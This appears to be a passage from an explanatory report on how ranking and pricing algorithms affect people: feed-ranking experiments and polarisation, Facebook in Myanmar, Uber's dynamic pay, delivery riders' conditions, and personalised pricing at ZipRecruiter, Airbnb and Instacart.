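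The experiments also changed only the participants' feeds. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from ranking which kinds of post spread, and gradually change what they write. If politicians and journalists have spent years writing for the ranked feed, a chronological feed will contain much of the same material. An experiment on a few thousand readers can't measure this effect.

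A newer trial on X did find that ranking affected political opinions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to keep either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing*, people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. They engaged more with the platform, but the researchers found no significant effect on hostility towards the other party, according to We Demain's *Algorithme de X*.

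Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one changed people's views very little. The researchers think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, many run by conservative activists, which they kept following after the switch. A company can reverse a change to its ranking in a day, but the effects may remain. Whether a shift to the right is harmful depends on one's politics, so the trial is better evidence that ranking has side effects than that they are bad.

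Results from video recommendations are closer to those from Facebook. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) describes three experiments in which people received either balanced or slanted recommendations for videos about gun policy or the minimum wage. The slant had little effect on polarisation, at least in the short term.

### Moving hostile posts down

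A more direct test is to change only the posts that critics worry about. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on X, run without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feed before it appeared. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hatred of the other party and support for political violence. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile, and about one post in ten did.

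The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. Participants saw their normal feed for the first three days. Then some got a feed with hostile posts moved far down, others got one with hostile posts added, and control groups kept the normal feed.

The first change cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%. The day after the experiment, participants with this feed rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Participants who saw more hostile posts became 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4 while people were scrolling, but these effects had faded by the final survey.

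Two degrees is a small change, though Piccardi and colleagues calculate that it equals about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between Americans of different parties. The two groups moved in opposite directions, which makes chance a less likely explanation. However, the experiment took place in an election year, and the participants were all Democrats or Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and saw a fair amount of politics there. Less political users would probably have changed less.

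The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in engagement, but accounts of the 2025 version in *Science* describe a modest loss. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. According to ScienceBlog, they saw fewer posts but reacted to a slightly higher share of them. So the omitted value improved while the objective fell, as the mathematical models predict, though the loss was small.

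### Five alternatives over six months

Ten days may be too short for people to tire of a new feed or get used to it. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger test on Facebook, Reddit and X. Their final sample was 9,386 Americans, whose feeds they changed between September 2024 and February 2025. Participants kept the normal feed or got one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

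- Posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning moved up.
- Those posts moved up, and insults and moral outrage moved down.
- Posts that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans replaced some political posts.
- Posts likely to interest supporters of both parties replaced other political posts.
- News from 95 credible sources with varied politics appeared among the usual posts.

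Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees. On a broader index of polarisation, chosen in advance, the improvement was only 0.027 standard deviations. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effects on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, which didn't improve even among people given the feed with extra news.

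The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so a result that would occur by chance one time in 20 is not very strong evidence by itself. But all five feeds were estimated to reduce polarisation, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although those who dropped out didn't differ noticeably between the groups.

The feeds barely changed how much time people spent on the platforms. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. If the increase on X is real, X's own ranking wasn't maximising time on the site, and the company could have reduced polarisation while gaining some engagement. The extension worked only on computers, so the experiment didn't measure what people did on their phones, where most social media use takes place.

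Users of the altered feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The feeds with extra news and with challenges to stereotypes were mainly responsible, perhaps because they showed people unwelcome posts from accounts they hadn't chosen to follow. The most promising feed, which moved constructive posts up and outrage down, reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations without a clear loss in users' experience.

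Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people who post would then have a reason to be more constructive. That's plausible, but posters might also learn to write hostile posts that the software misclassifies as constructive.

### Facebook in Myanmar

Experiments on American users can provide little evidence about the gravest accusation against engagement ranking, which is that it contributed to violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Hatred of the Rohingya had been spreading on Facebook for years when Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against them in August 2017. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh.

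A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in Myanmar, where most users equated it with the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. Amnesty International concluded in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya and that the company had contributed substantially to the violations of their rights.

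Facebook accepted part of the criticism. In 2018 it banned the head of Myanmar's army, hired more reviewers who could read Burmese, and admitted that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. It has not accepted that it owes the Rohingya compensation. When refugees asked it to pay for a $1 million education project, it declined, saying that it doesn't engage directly in philanthropy.

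Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that contributes to a violation should help to remedy it, so it matters how much of the harm came from ranking. Neither report could determine this. The army ran its own propaganda pages on Facebook, and a chronological feed would also have delivered their posts to their followers. Facebook had very few staff who could read Burmese, so hateful posts stayed up whatever their position in the feed. The state had also persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived. To measure ranking's share of the harm, researchers would need a similar population that used Facebook at the same time without engagement ranking, and there wasn't one.

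The most direct evidence concerns a video by Wirathu, a monk known for inciting hatred of Muslims. According to Amnesty International, Facebook staff found in 2020 that more than 70% of the video's views came from the software suggesting it after another video. This is strong evidence that recommendations spread the video, but it doesn't show how many viewers changed their minds or what they did as a result, and it dates from three years after the massacres.

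The null results from the United States also don't establish how far Facebook contributed to the violence against the Rohingya. They concern average attitudes, and violence can grow if a few people become much more extreme while the average barely moves. The Rohingya were also in danger whether or not they used Facebook, so a survey of users would have missed the people who suffered most. The UN mission called for an independent study of how far posts on Facebook had led to violence. A company can stop recommending calls for violence without knowing exactly how much violence they cause, and it would lose little by doing so.

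### Who gets an audience

Ranking also determines which musicians, writers and sellers find customers. Ranking software tends to show already popular items more often than their quality warrants, which researchers call popularity bias. Items near the top get more clicks because more people see them, and the software then counts those clicks as evidence that the items should rank highly.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) measured this kind of feedback in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They let 14,341 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download those they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others belonged to one of eight separate groups and could see how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song.

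The download counts made the hits bigger and harder to predict, especially when the website listed the songs in order of popularity. One song that ranked 26th among listeners who couldn't see the counts came first in one of the eight groups and 40th in another. Quality did matter, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but success for the songs in between depended largely on luck.

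*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used data from searches in which the travel site Expedia listed hotels in random order. Hotels near the top got more clicks, but once people had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it. A hotel far down the list therefore loses guests who might have been happy with it.

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithmic feed showed fewer posts from traditional news outlets and more from political activists than its chronological feed did. This could affect what people publish as well as what they read, since a newspaper that loses its audience has less money for reporting.

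But optimising for engagement doesn't always favour whoever is already popular. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, reports an experiment on Spotify. Some users got podcast recommendations based on their own tastes, while others saw the podcasts most popular among people of similar age and sex. Compared with the popular podcasts, the personal recommendations raised podcast listening by 29%. They made each person's listening about 12% less diverse, but diversity across all listeners rose by 6%, because different people heard different podcasts.

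## Pay and work records from ride-hailing and delivery platforms

Uber's software assigns each trip and sets what the passenger pays and what the driver earns. Records from British Uber drivers show that hourly pay fell after the company began setting fares and pay separately, mostly because drivers spent more unpaid time waiting for trips. The records can't show how much of the fall the new pricing caused. Earlier studies, however, found large benefits for passengers and for drivers who value flexible hours.

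### How pay separated from fares

When Uber arrived in the UK, the fare depended on the distance and duration of the trip, and Uber kept a fixed share of it, at first 20% and later 25%. At 25%, the driver received £15 from a £20 fare and £18 from a £24 fare. A higher fare therefore helped both the company and the driver, even if the company gave no thought to drivers' income.

Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the UK by that summer. Binns, Stein and colleagues explain in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) that the fare and the driver's pay now vary independently. The software calculates both from the pickup point, the destination, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose. Uber keeps whatever remains. If a passenger pays £24 and a driver accepts £14, Uber keeps £10, so its take rate (its share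 of the passenger's payment) is 42%. On some trips Uber pays the driver more than the passenger pays and makes a loss.

The software shows a driver a trip and its pay, and the driver has a few seconds to decide. *The human price of dynamic pay*, Sharp's collection of interviews for Britain's Trades Union Congress, quotes a London driver who gets six seconds. Drivers suspect that they get fewer offers if they refuse trips. Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company would focus on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver".

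Uber hasn't published its objective, so outsiders can't tell whether drivers' income has any weight in it. But separating pay from fares changed the company's incentives. Under a fixed commission, Uber could earn more from a trip only if the driver did too, whereas now it can also earn more by finding a driver who will accept less.

### Records of 1.5 million trips

Uber removed passengers' fares from drivers' earnings reports and forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid. However, UK law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers, helped 258 drivers request theirs. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. They have no trip number linking fares to payments, so the researchers matched the two by time.

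| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median take rate | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's mean take rate | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's surplus per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it, and are adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs, such as fuel and insurance. The surplus is the revenue from an hour of a driver's trips minus the driver's pay, before Uber's other costs. It rose by 38% between the period from 2020 to early 2022 and the period from March 2023 to October 2024. The year in between is left out because the records lack usable fares for it. Binns and colleagues don't mention adjusting the surplus for inflation. The retail price index, which they used to adjust pay, rose by more than a quarter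 between the midpoints of the two periods. If the surplus is unadjusted, its real increase was about a tenth.

The researchers had continuous records for 114 drivers, from a year before the change to a year after it. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The study describes this as a larger drop than the one across all drivers, which makes sense only if these figures, unlike the others, are not adjusted for inflation.

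The study also reports that the pay of the 93 and the 21 had been similar before the change and then diverged. That is weak evidence of growing inequality, since any two groups sorted by whether their pay rose or fell will diverge. The proportion of drivers whose pay fell is more informative. The drivers who gained had accepted slightly more of the trips they were offered, but didn't differ clearly from the others in experience or hours.

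### A stable average and a larger cut

Uber has said that its take rate remained stable for many years, and the mean take rate per trip supports this. But that mean gives every trip equal weight, whether the fare is £5 or £50. Three hypothetical trips show how Uber can keep a larger share of total fares while the mean stays the same.

| | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | £10 | £20 | £30 | £60 |
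| Driver's pay with a fixed 25% commission | £7.50 | £15 | £22.50 | £45 |
| Driver's pay with a variable take rate | £9.50 | £14.20 | £17.70 | £41.40 |
| Variable take rate | 5% | 29% | 41% | 31% |

The three variable rates have a mean of 25% and a median of 29%, as in the study. But Uber keeps £18.60 instead of £15, 24% more, because it takes the largest share of the most expensive trip. Binns and colleagues explain the rise in surplus this way. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025) reported that the commission had risen from about 25% to 29% without saying that 29% was the median, which makes Uber's claim look false. Both figures are correct, but neither is the share of passengers' money that Uber keeps.

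The researchers also found that on trips where Uber took a larger share, passengers paid more per minute and drivers earned less per minute. The study concludes that drivers are worse off on higher-value fares, but this doesn't follow, because the researchers grouped the trips by Uber's share. Even if fares and pay varied independently, Uber's share would be largest on trips with high fares and low pay. The pattern does confirm that drivers no longer automatically benefit when passengers pay more.

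Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing drivers its average take rate for each week, though still not for each trip. In the United States, the FairFare project collects drivers' records to estimate take rates. The project influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell drivers the fare before they accept a trip.

### Who pays for waiting

In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available for trips. Uber still pays them only from when they accept a trip until they drop off the passenger. In the records, hourly pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work, but by 3% if it doesn't.

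The two measures are related:

pay per hour logged in = pay per busy hour × share of time busy

The figures imply that drivers were busy about 60% of the time before the change and 53% after it. If they had stayed busy 60% of the time, pay per hour logged in would have fallen from £22.20 to about £21.50 instead of £19.06. So roughly four-fifths of the loss came from extra waiting, and the rest from lower pay for the time Uber counts.

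Suppose passengers need 60 hours of driving in one hour of the evening, and the platform pays drivers £36 for each. With 100 drivers logged in, each earns £21.60 on average. If the platform recruits another 20, the average falls to £18. The platform pays £2,160 either way, or £36 per hour of driving. Passengers probably get a car sooner with more drivers, because an idle driver is more likely to be nearby. A platform that ignores drivers' waiting time therefore has good reason to recruit more of them, and its own measure of hourly pay won't show that each driver earns less.

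Unpaid waiting is common elsewhere too. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that platform workers in the United States and a dozen other countries said they spent 30% to 50% of their working hours waiting without pay. Sharp cites a British study in which drivers and delivery riders reported waiting for jobs for an average of ten hours a week. These are workers' own estimates, whereas Uber's logs record the time directly.

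The logs may overstate how much drivers lose by waiting. Drivers can wait at home or log in to two apps at once, and they lose less in an hour spent that way than in an hour parked near an airport. Before the apps, minicab drivers also waited unpaid for human dispatchers, often after paying the firm a weekly fee, but the study has no records from them to compare.

Higher pay per trip may not solve the problem either. In *Pricing in Designed Markets*, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle studied fare rises in American cities when drivers still received a fixed share of the fare. Drivers' hourly earnings rose at first but returned to roughly their earlier level after about eight weeks, because drivers worked more hours and were busy for less of the time. Kaplow and Shavell predicted this effect. To protect hourly income, a platform would have to limit the number of drivers or pay for waiting, which some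 of the pay floors discussed later do in effect.

### Whether drivers can predict their pay

Drivers learn from experience which trips pay well. To test whether that knowledge still helped after the change, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in a later year. The model used more than 60 facts about each trip, such as distance, duration and time of day. Its score is 1 if its predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average.

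A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 for 2023, which is far worse than guessing. A model trained on trips from 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024. Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers' earlier knowledge may no longer help them, but that drivers could gradually learn the new pattern.

Their other results cast doubt on even this conclusion. A model trained on trips from 2017 and another trained on trips from 2019 both scored 0.83 for 2024. If dynamic pricing had made old patterns useless, those models should have failed too. A score as bad as −54 may mean that the data changed. Uber changed the contents of the fare field in 2022, though it isn't clear whether this affected the models.

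The test also leaves out much of what drivers complain about. It predicts the pay for a trip whose details are already known, but not which trips a driver will receive or how long the driver will wait between them. Weekly income could therefore be hard to predict even if pay for each trip followed a regular pattern.

### Uber's reply and the question of cause

Uber said it did not recognise the study's figures, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). It said its UK drivers took home over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from the same period a year earlier, and that each driver gets a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber received. It added that drivers choose their own hours and see the details of a trip before accepting it.

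The £1 billion doesn't contradict the study, because total earnings can rise while hourly earnings fall if there are more drivers or they work longer hours. In the example above, total pay stays at £2,160 while each driver's income falls by a sixth. Uber could settle the matter by publishing pay per hour logged in for all its drivers.

The study has serious limits. Its 258 volunteers are a tiny share of Uber's roughly 100,000 UK drivers, and drivers with complaints may have been more likely to request their data. Of the volunteers, 58% were under 40, compared with 32% of London's private-hire drivers. But the figures come from Uber's own records, so unhappy drivers couldn't have exaggerated them.

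The cause of the fall in pay is harder to establish. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that passenger demand, traffic, the number of drivers and drivers' behaviour may all have changed over the same period. Drivers in their workshop blamed a recruitment drive for the longer waits. The year before the change may also have been unusually good, because drivers were scarce in Britain as demand recovered from the pandemic. The variation in take rates clearly comes from dynamic pricing, since take rates can't vary under a fixed commission, but the waits might have grown even without dynamic pricing.

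A better test would compare cities that got dynamic pricing early with those that got it later. Uber hasn't published the dates, and most of the drivers in the study work in London.

### What passengers and drivers gain

*Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (Cohen, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) estimated how much passengers benefited from Uber, measured as the difference between the most they would have paid and what they paid. The researchers, some of whom worked for Uber, used the company's rounding of prices when demand was high. If the software calculated a fare of 1.249 times the normal level, the passenger saw 1.2, but at 1.251 the passenger saw 1.3. Conditions were almost identical in the two cases, so a difference in how many people booked showed how they responded to the price.

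"Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus: The Case of Uber" estimated that Uber passengers in four American cities gained $2.9 billion in 2015, or about $1.60 for every dollar they spent. On average, a passenger who paid $10 would have paid up to $26. The estimate depends on the alternatives passengers had when they requested a ride, so it doesn't show how much they would lose if a rival app replaced Uber. Drivers still received a fixed share of each fare in 2015, so the estimate also doesn't show that variable take rates are necessary.

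Drivers gain from choosing their hours. Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Flexible Work*, used records from almost 200,000 American Uber drivers to estimate the lowest pay each would accept at different times. A parent might accept $10 an hour in the morning but want $50 when school ends. The study found that drivers gained more than twice as much from Uber's arrangement as they would from less flexible ones. The hourly pay figures also leave out this benefit, so a driver who earns less per hour than in an ordinary job may still be better off.

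But flexibility is worth less to people who depend on the platform for most of their income. One driver Sharp interviewed called flexibility "a big hype", because he has to work when passengers want to travel to earn anything. Another had gone from working ten hours a day to twelve to make up for lower pay. Sharp interviewed only 11 workers, and did so for a report that calls for an end to dynamic pay, so the interviews can't show how common such experiences are.

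### A pay gap without a gender rule

Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021) examined the pay of more than a million American Uber drivers in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*. Uber's pay formula did not use gender, so men and women earned the same for the same trip. But men earned about 7% more per hour.

The researchers traced the gap to three causes. Men drove slightly faster and so completed more trips, which explained about half of the gap. Experience on the platform helps drivers choose better trips, and men had more of it, partly because they worked longer hours and were less likely to quit. Men also drove in more profitable places, mainly because of where they lived. The researchers found no sign that discrimination by passengers contributed to the gap.

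Removing gender from the formula therefore doesn't guarantee equal pay, because the formula rewards things that differ between men and women on average. Whether the gap is unfair depends on the cause. A platform might reasonably reward speed less for the sake of safety, though few people would want Uber to pay women extra to cancel out what men gain by driving faster. It could also teach new drivers what experienced ones have learned. Only about ten of the British drivers were women, too few to tell whether dynamic pricing has changed the gap.

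### Delivery riders in France

*Santé et conditions de vie et de travail des livreurs des plateformes* (Bousmah, Poperl and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 1,004 food delivery riders in Paris and Bordeaux between January and July 2025. There is no list of riders from which to draw a random sample, because many work through somebody else's account. The interviewers therefore approached riders where they wait for orders and at riders' support centres, and offered each a €15 voucher.

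The riders worked 63 hours a week on average, including waiting, and earned €5.83 an hour before expenses, about half the French minimum wage. After expenses they kept €880 a month, or roughly €3.50 an hour. Delivery provided most of the income for 91% of them. Only 2% had worked for more than one platform in the previous month, so riders were rarely earning money on another app while they waited.

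Some of the missing money went to account owners rather than the platforms. About 74% of the riders rented an account, typically for €528 a month. Nearly two-thirds of the immigrants among them had no residence permit, and nine in ten of those said they would stop delivering full-time if they got one. So immigration law probably explains much of why they accept such low pay. But the €5.83 is what they earned before paying rent, so rent doesn't explain it. If a platform's software looks for the lowest pay that someone will accept, people with few alternatives will bring that figure down.

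The researchers approached riders at waiting places, so their sample probably included too many who wait a lot. Riders may also overestimate their hours. For 305 Deliveroo riders, the researchers partly reconstructed working time from the app and got 57 hours a week, not the 66 the riders had reported. That raised estimated hourly pay from €5.65 to €6.22. The app can miss work done through another account, so actual hourly pay may lie between these two figures, but both are very low.

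Other research suggests that such long weeks are common. Vernet, Dablanc and colleagues (2026) surveyed riders in Paris and Lyon in October 2025 for *Étude sur les livreurs des plateformes de livraison instantanée*. The French transport laboratory LVMT (2026) reports that about three-quarters of riders in the two cities work six or seven days a week, and that Paris riders average 8 hours 35 minutes a day.

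Software is only partly responsible for these conditions. Still, 63% of the riders in Paris and Bordeaux said the platform gave them no information about how it assigns deliveries, and 74% said they followed its instructions for fear of being disconnected. The EU Platform Work Directive, which a later section covers, is meant to address both problems.

### Accidents

Of the French riders, 59% had had at least one accident at work. Anke, Heintzen and colleagues surveyed delivery riders in Germany online from February to April 2026 for *Sicher unterwegs auf zwei Rädern*. The 709 riders in the final sample reported an average of 0.91 accidents over the previous 12 months, although most worked fewer than 20 hours a week. About 71% of the accidents involved no other road user, and slippery surfaces were the most common cause.

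Human Rights Watch cites this survey's figure of about five accidents a year for riders in their first year, which exaggerates how many accidents they have. Few riders had five. The researchers divided each person's accidents by the time they had worked, so someone who had worked for two months and had one accident counts as having six a year. New riders still seem to be at greater risk.

The German survey can't show whether pay per delivery, which rewards riders for hurrying, leads to more accidents, because 87% of the riders were paid for their time and most worked for one company, Lieferando, which employs them directly. Their frequent accidents suggest that hourly pay doesn't make the job safe. Riders paid per delivery might have even more accidents, but researchers would need to compare the two groups in the same city and weather to find out. The respondents were also volunteers, and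 riders who had been in an accident may have been more willing to take part.

A delivery company could include accidents in its objective and, for instance, send fewer riders out on icy evenings. But it would first need to know about the accidents. Among riders whose accidents didn't lead to a long absence from work, about half never told their employer.

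## Price records and audits of pricing software

The kind of software that offers each driver a different payment can also quote each customer a different price. In a pricing experiment at the American job site ZipRecruiter, economists estimated that personalised prices would be lower for most customers, but that customers as a group would lose more than the company gained. It is harder to prove that shops already use personal data this way. A study of the grocery service Instacart found different prices for the same goods, but no sign that the prices depended on who was shopping. There is also evidence that pricing software can weaken competition, which raises prices for everyone.

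### How software finds the most profitable price

ZipRecruiter charges employers a monthly fee to advertise jobs and see suitable candidates. For *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022), the company let Dubé and Misra vary this fee for new customers, mostly firms with fewer than 50 employees. In the first experiment, in 2015, each of 7,867 employers saw one of ten prices, chosen at random. The usual price was $99. The table shows five of the ten prices.

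| Monthly price | Share of employers who bought | Revenue per employer who saw the price |
|---|---|---|
| $19 | 36% | $7 |
| $99 | 24% | $24 |
| $199 | 18% | $36 |
| $249 | 17% | $42 |
| $399 | 11% | $44 |

Serving one more employer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue is a good measure of profit. By that measure, $99 was far too low, because doubling the price drove away only a quarter of the buyers.

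To personalise the price, the software has to estimate how each employer would respond to prices it never saw. Dubé and Misra used a standard formula:

chance of buying = 1 / (1 + e^(b × price − a))

Here *a* reflects how much an employer wants the service and *b* how sensitive it is to price. The software estimated both from answers to sign-up questions, such as the employer's state, the type of job and the benefits on offer. It then looked for the price that maximises price × chance of buying. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.01, that price is about $157, and 36% of such employers buy. If employers are half as sensitive to price, so that *b* is 0.005, the best price doubles to $313 and the same share buy.

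This calculation does not depend on why a customer is insensitive to price. The customer may be rich, or may be poor and have nowhere else to buy.

### Cheaper for poorer buyers, worse for buyers as a group

Suppose a shop sells a product that costs nothing to make. Of its six richer shoppers, four would pay up to £40 and two up to £36. Of its ten poorer shoppers, four would pay up to £24 and six up to £12. If the shop has to charge everyone the same price, it earns the most at £24. If its software can tell the two groups apart, the shop earns the most by charging the richer group £36 and the poorer group £12.

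| | One price (£24) | Personalised prices (£36 and £12) |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 10 | 16 |
| Richer shoppers' gain | £88 | £16 |
| Poorer shoppers' gain | £0 | £48 |
| Shop's revenue | £240 | £336 |

A shopper's gain is the most they would have paid minus what they paid. With personalised prices, all ten of the poorer shoppers get the product instead of four, and the shop earns £96 more. The poorer shoppers' total gain rises by £48 but the richer shoppers' falls by £72, so shoppers as a group gain £24 less. The change is still an improvement for shoppers overall if a pound matters more than one and a half times as much to the poorer shoppers as to the richer ones.

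*Personalized Discounts, Public Gains*, from the technology trade association CCIA, cites a test by the economist Hal Varian, under which total gains have probably risen if a company sells more with personalised prices. The shop passes this test, with total gains rising from £328 to £400, but the test doesn't show who receives the gains.

### What personalised prices did at ZipRecruiter

Dubé and Misra used their estimates to compare the most profitable single price, $327, with personalised prices. The software recommended prices from $126 to $6,292, and managers said they wouldn't charge more than $499, partly because they feared angering customers. The amounts in the table are per employer who reached the payment page, including those who didn't buy.

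| | One price ($327) | Personalised, no cap | Personalised, $499 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who buy | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| Company's revenue | $39 | $47 | $42 |
| Employers' gain | $95 | $71 | $93 |

Without the cap, employers lost about three dollars for every extra dollar the company earned. The cap removed most of that loss, and the company still earned 8% more than with a single price. The cap is a good example of a simple constraint that protects a value left out of the objective while reducing the objective only modestly. However, the size of the loss without the cap is uncertain because nobody in the experiment saw a price above $399.

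About 63% of employers would have paid less than $327, with or without the cap. They tended to be small firms and firms offering part-time work, while larger firms with generous benefits tended to pay more. Dubé and Misra also tried welfare measures that give more weight to employers who gain little from the service. Even without the cap, personalised prices scored higher on these measures, by 1% or 39% depending on the size of the extra weight.

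Every price the model recommended was above the $99 ZipRecruiter had actually been charging, so every customer would have paid more than before. In a second experiment, revenue per employer was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalised prices capped at $499. About four-fifths of the increase came from charging everyone $249, and the further gain from personalised prices could be chance (p = 0.07). ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249.

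The researchers also calculated what would happen if the company could use only some of the data. All 62 combinations they tried left employers as a group worse off than the single price of $327, but employers didn't always do better when the software used less data. They did worse when it used only their job benefits than when it also used the type of company and the number of vacancies. A privacy law that removes a few kinds of data could therefore leave buyers worse off. These customers were businesses buying one online service, so the figures may not apply to families buying food.

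### Airbnb's pricing tool

Airbnb offers hosts a free tool, Smart Pricing, that adjusts their prices automatically. Zhang, Mehta and colleagues (2021) studied how it affected the revenue gap between white and Black hosts. Before the tool was introduced, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more on average, according to ShortTermRentalz. The Rotman School of Management, where one of the researchers works, reports that adopting the tool raised daily revenue by $13.92 for Black hosts and $5.22 for white hosts. Among adopters, the gap fell by 71%, to $3.46.

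But Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt the tool, and the gap across all hosts grew to $14.30. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Algorithm Meant to Eliminate Racial Disparities in Airbnb Revenue* attributes the growth to unequal adoption, but the published figures don't support this. Suppose 20% of white hosts and 12% of Black hosts adopted the tool. Averaged over all hosts in each group, white hosts would gain about $1.04 a day and Black hosts about $1.67, so the gap should shrink slightly. Unequal adoption can explain why the tool did so little to close the gap, but something else must have widened it. Perhaps hosts without the tool lost guests to those who had it, or demand changed for unrelated reasons.

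The tool's formula doesn't use race. Shunyuan Zhang, one of the researchers, says the two groups seem to face different demand, so a formula that used race might earn more for both. Many people would object to such a formula on principle, and the Rotman School says US law forbids it. A simpler remedy would be to find out why Black hosts were reluctant to use the tool and encourage them to try it.

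### Ride-hailing fares by neighbourhood

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to publish their fares. Aylin Caliskan and Akshat Pandey combined data on more than 100 million trips with census records. They found that passengers paid more per mile when travelling to or from areas with many nonwhite or low-income residents, according to GW Today's *Rideshare Users Pay More in Low-Income and Minority Neighborhoods*. Block Club Chicago (2020) reported that Lyft called the analysis "deeply flawed" and said race played no part in its pricing. The researchers replied that they had measured an unintentional effect and couldn't establish its cause.

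Fares per mile can differ between areas even if the same formula applies everywhere. With a base charge of $3 plus $1 a mile, a two-mile trip costs $2.50 a mile and a ten-mile trip $1.30, so areas where people take short trips will look expensive. Fares may also rise where few drivers are available, regardless of any passenger's personal data. The extra cost still matters to someone with little money, but the remedy depends on the cause, and removing race from the formula won't help if the formula never used it.

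Taxi fares are the obvious baseline for ride-hailing prices, since passengers used taxis before the apps. In *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 81 million Chicago ride-hailing trips and used it to estimate what 5.8 million taxi trips would have cost on an app. The app would have been clearly cheaper for about 15% of them and clearly more expensive for fewer than 1%. The comparison leaves out service fees, which passengers also pay. It also doesn't break the results down by neighbourhood, so passengers in poorer areas could pay more than those in richer ones even if they pay less than they would for a taxi.

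### Instacart's price tests

In September 2025, volunteers in the United States put the same 18 to 20 groceries from the same shop into their Instacart baskets at the same time. The think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union ran five such tests at Target and Safeway shops. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 437 people submitted prices, of whom 193 supplied records complete enough to analyse.

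About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was 13% above the lowest on average, and at most 23% above it. Totals for the same basket varied by about 7%.

The 23% figure may reflect a discount for some shoppers rather than a surcharge for others. At a Safeway in Seattle, a box of crackers cost $3.99 for 8% of shoppers and $4.89 for 62%. If $4.89 was the normal price, the shoppers who paid $3.99 got an 18% discount. The researchers estimated that the differences could cost a family about $1,200 a year, or 7% of a typical grocery bill. That is roughly the difference between always getting the highest prices and always getting the lowest. A family that got a random mix of high and low prices would lose much less.

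Accounts conflict on whether the prices depended on personal data. The New York City Council later cited the 23% figure in its case against surveillance pricing. But Groundwork Collaborative compared prices by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart and found no meaningful differences. The test could easily have missed small differences because each shop had only about 39 usable participants, and the researchers didn't ask the Safeway shoppers about past use. Instacart said it had assigned shoppers to prices at random and used no personal data, and it rejected the $1,200 estimate. Shoppers fell into a few groups whose members saw identical prices, which is consistent with random assignment but also with assignment based on something the researchers hadn't measured.

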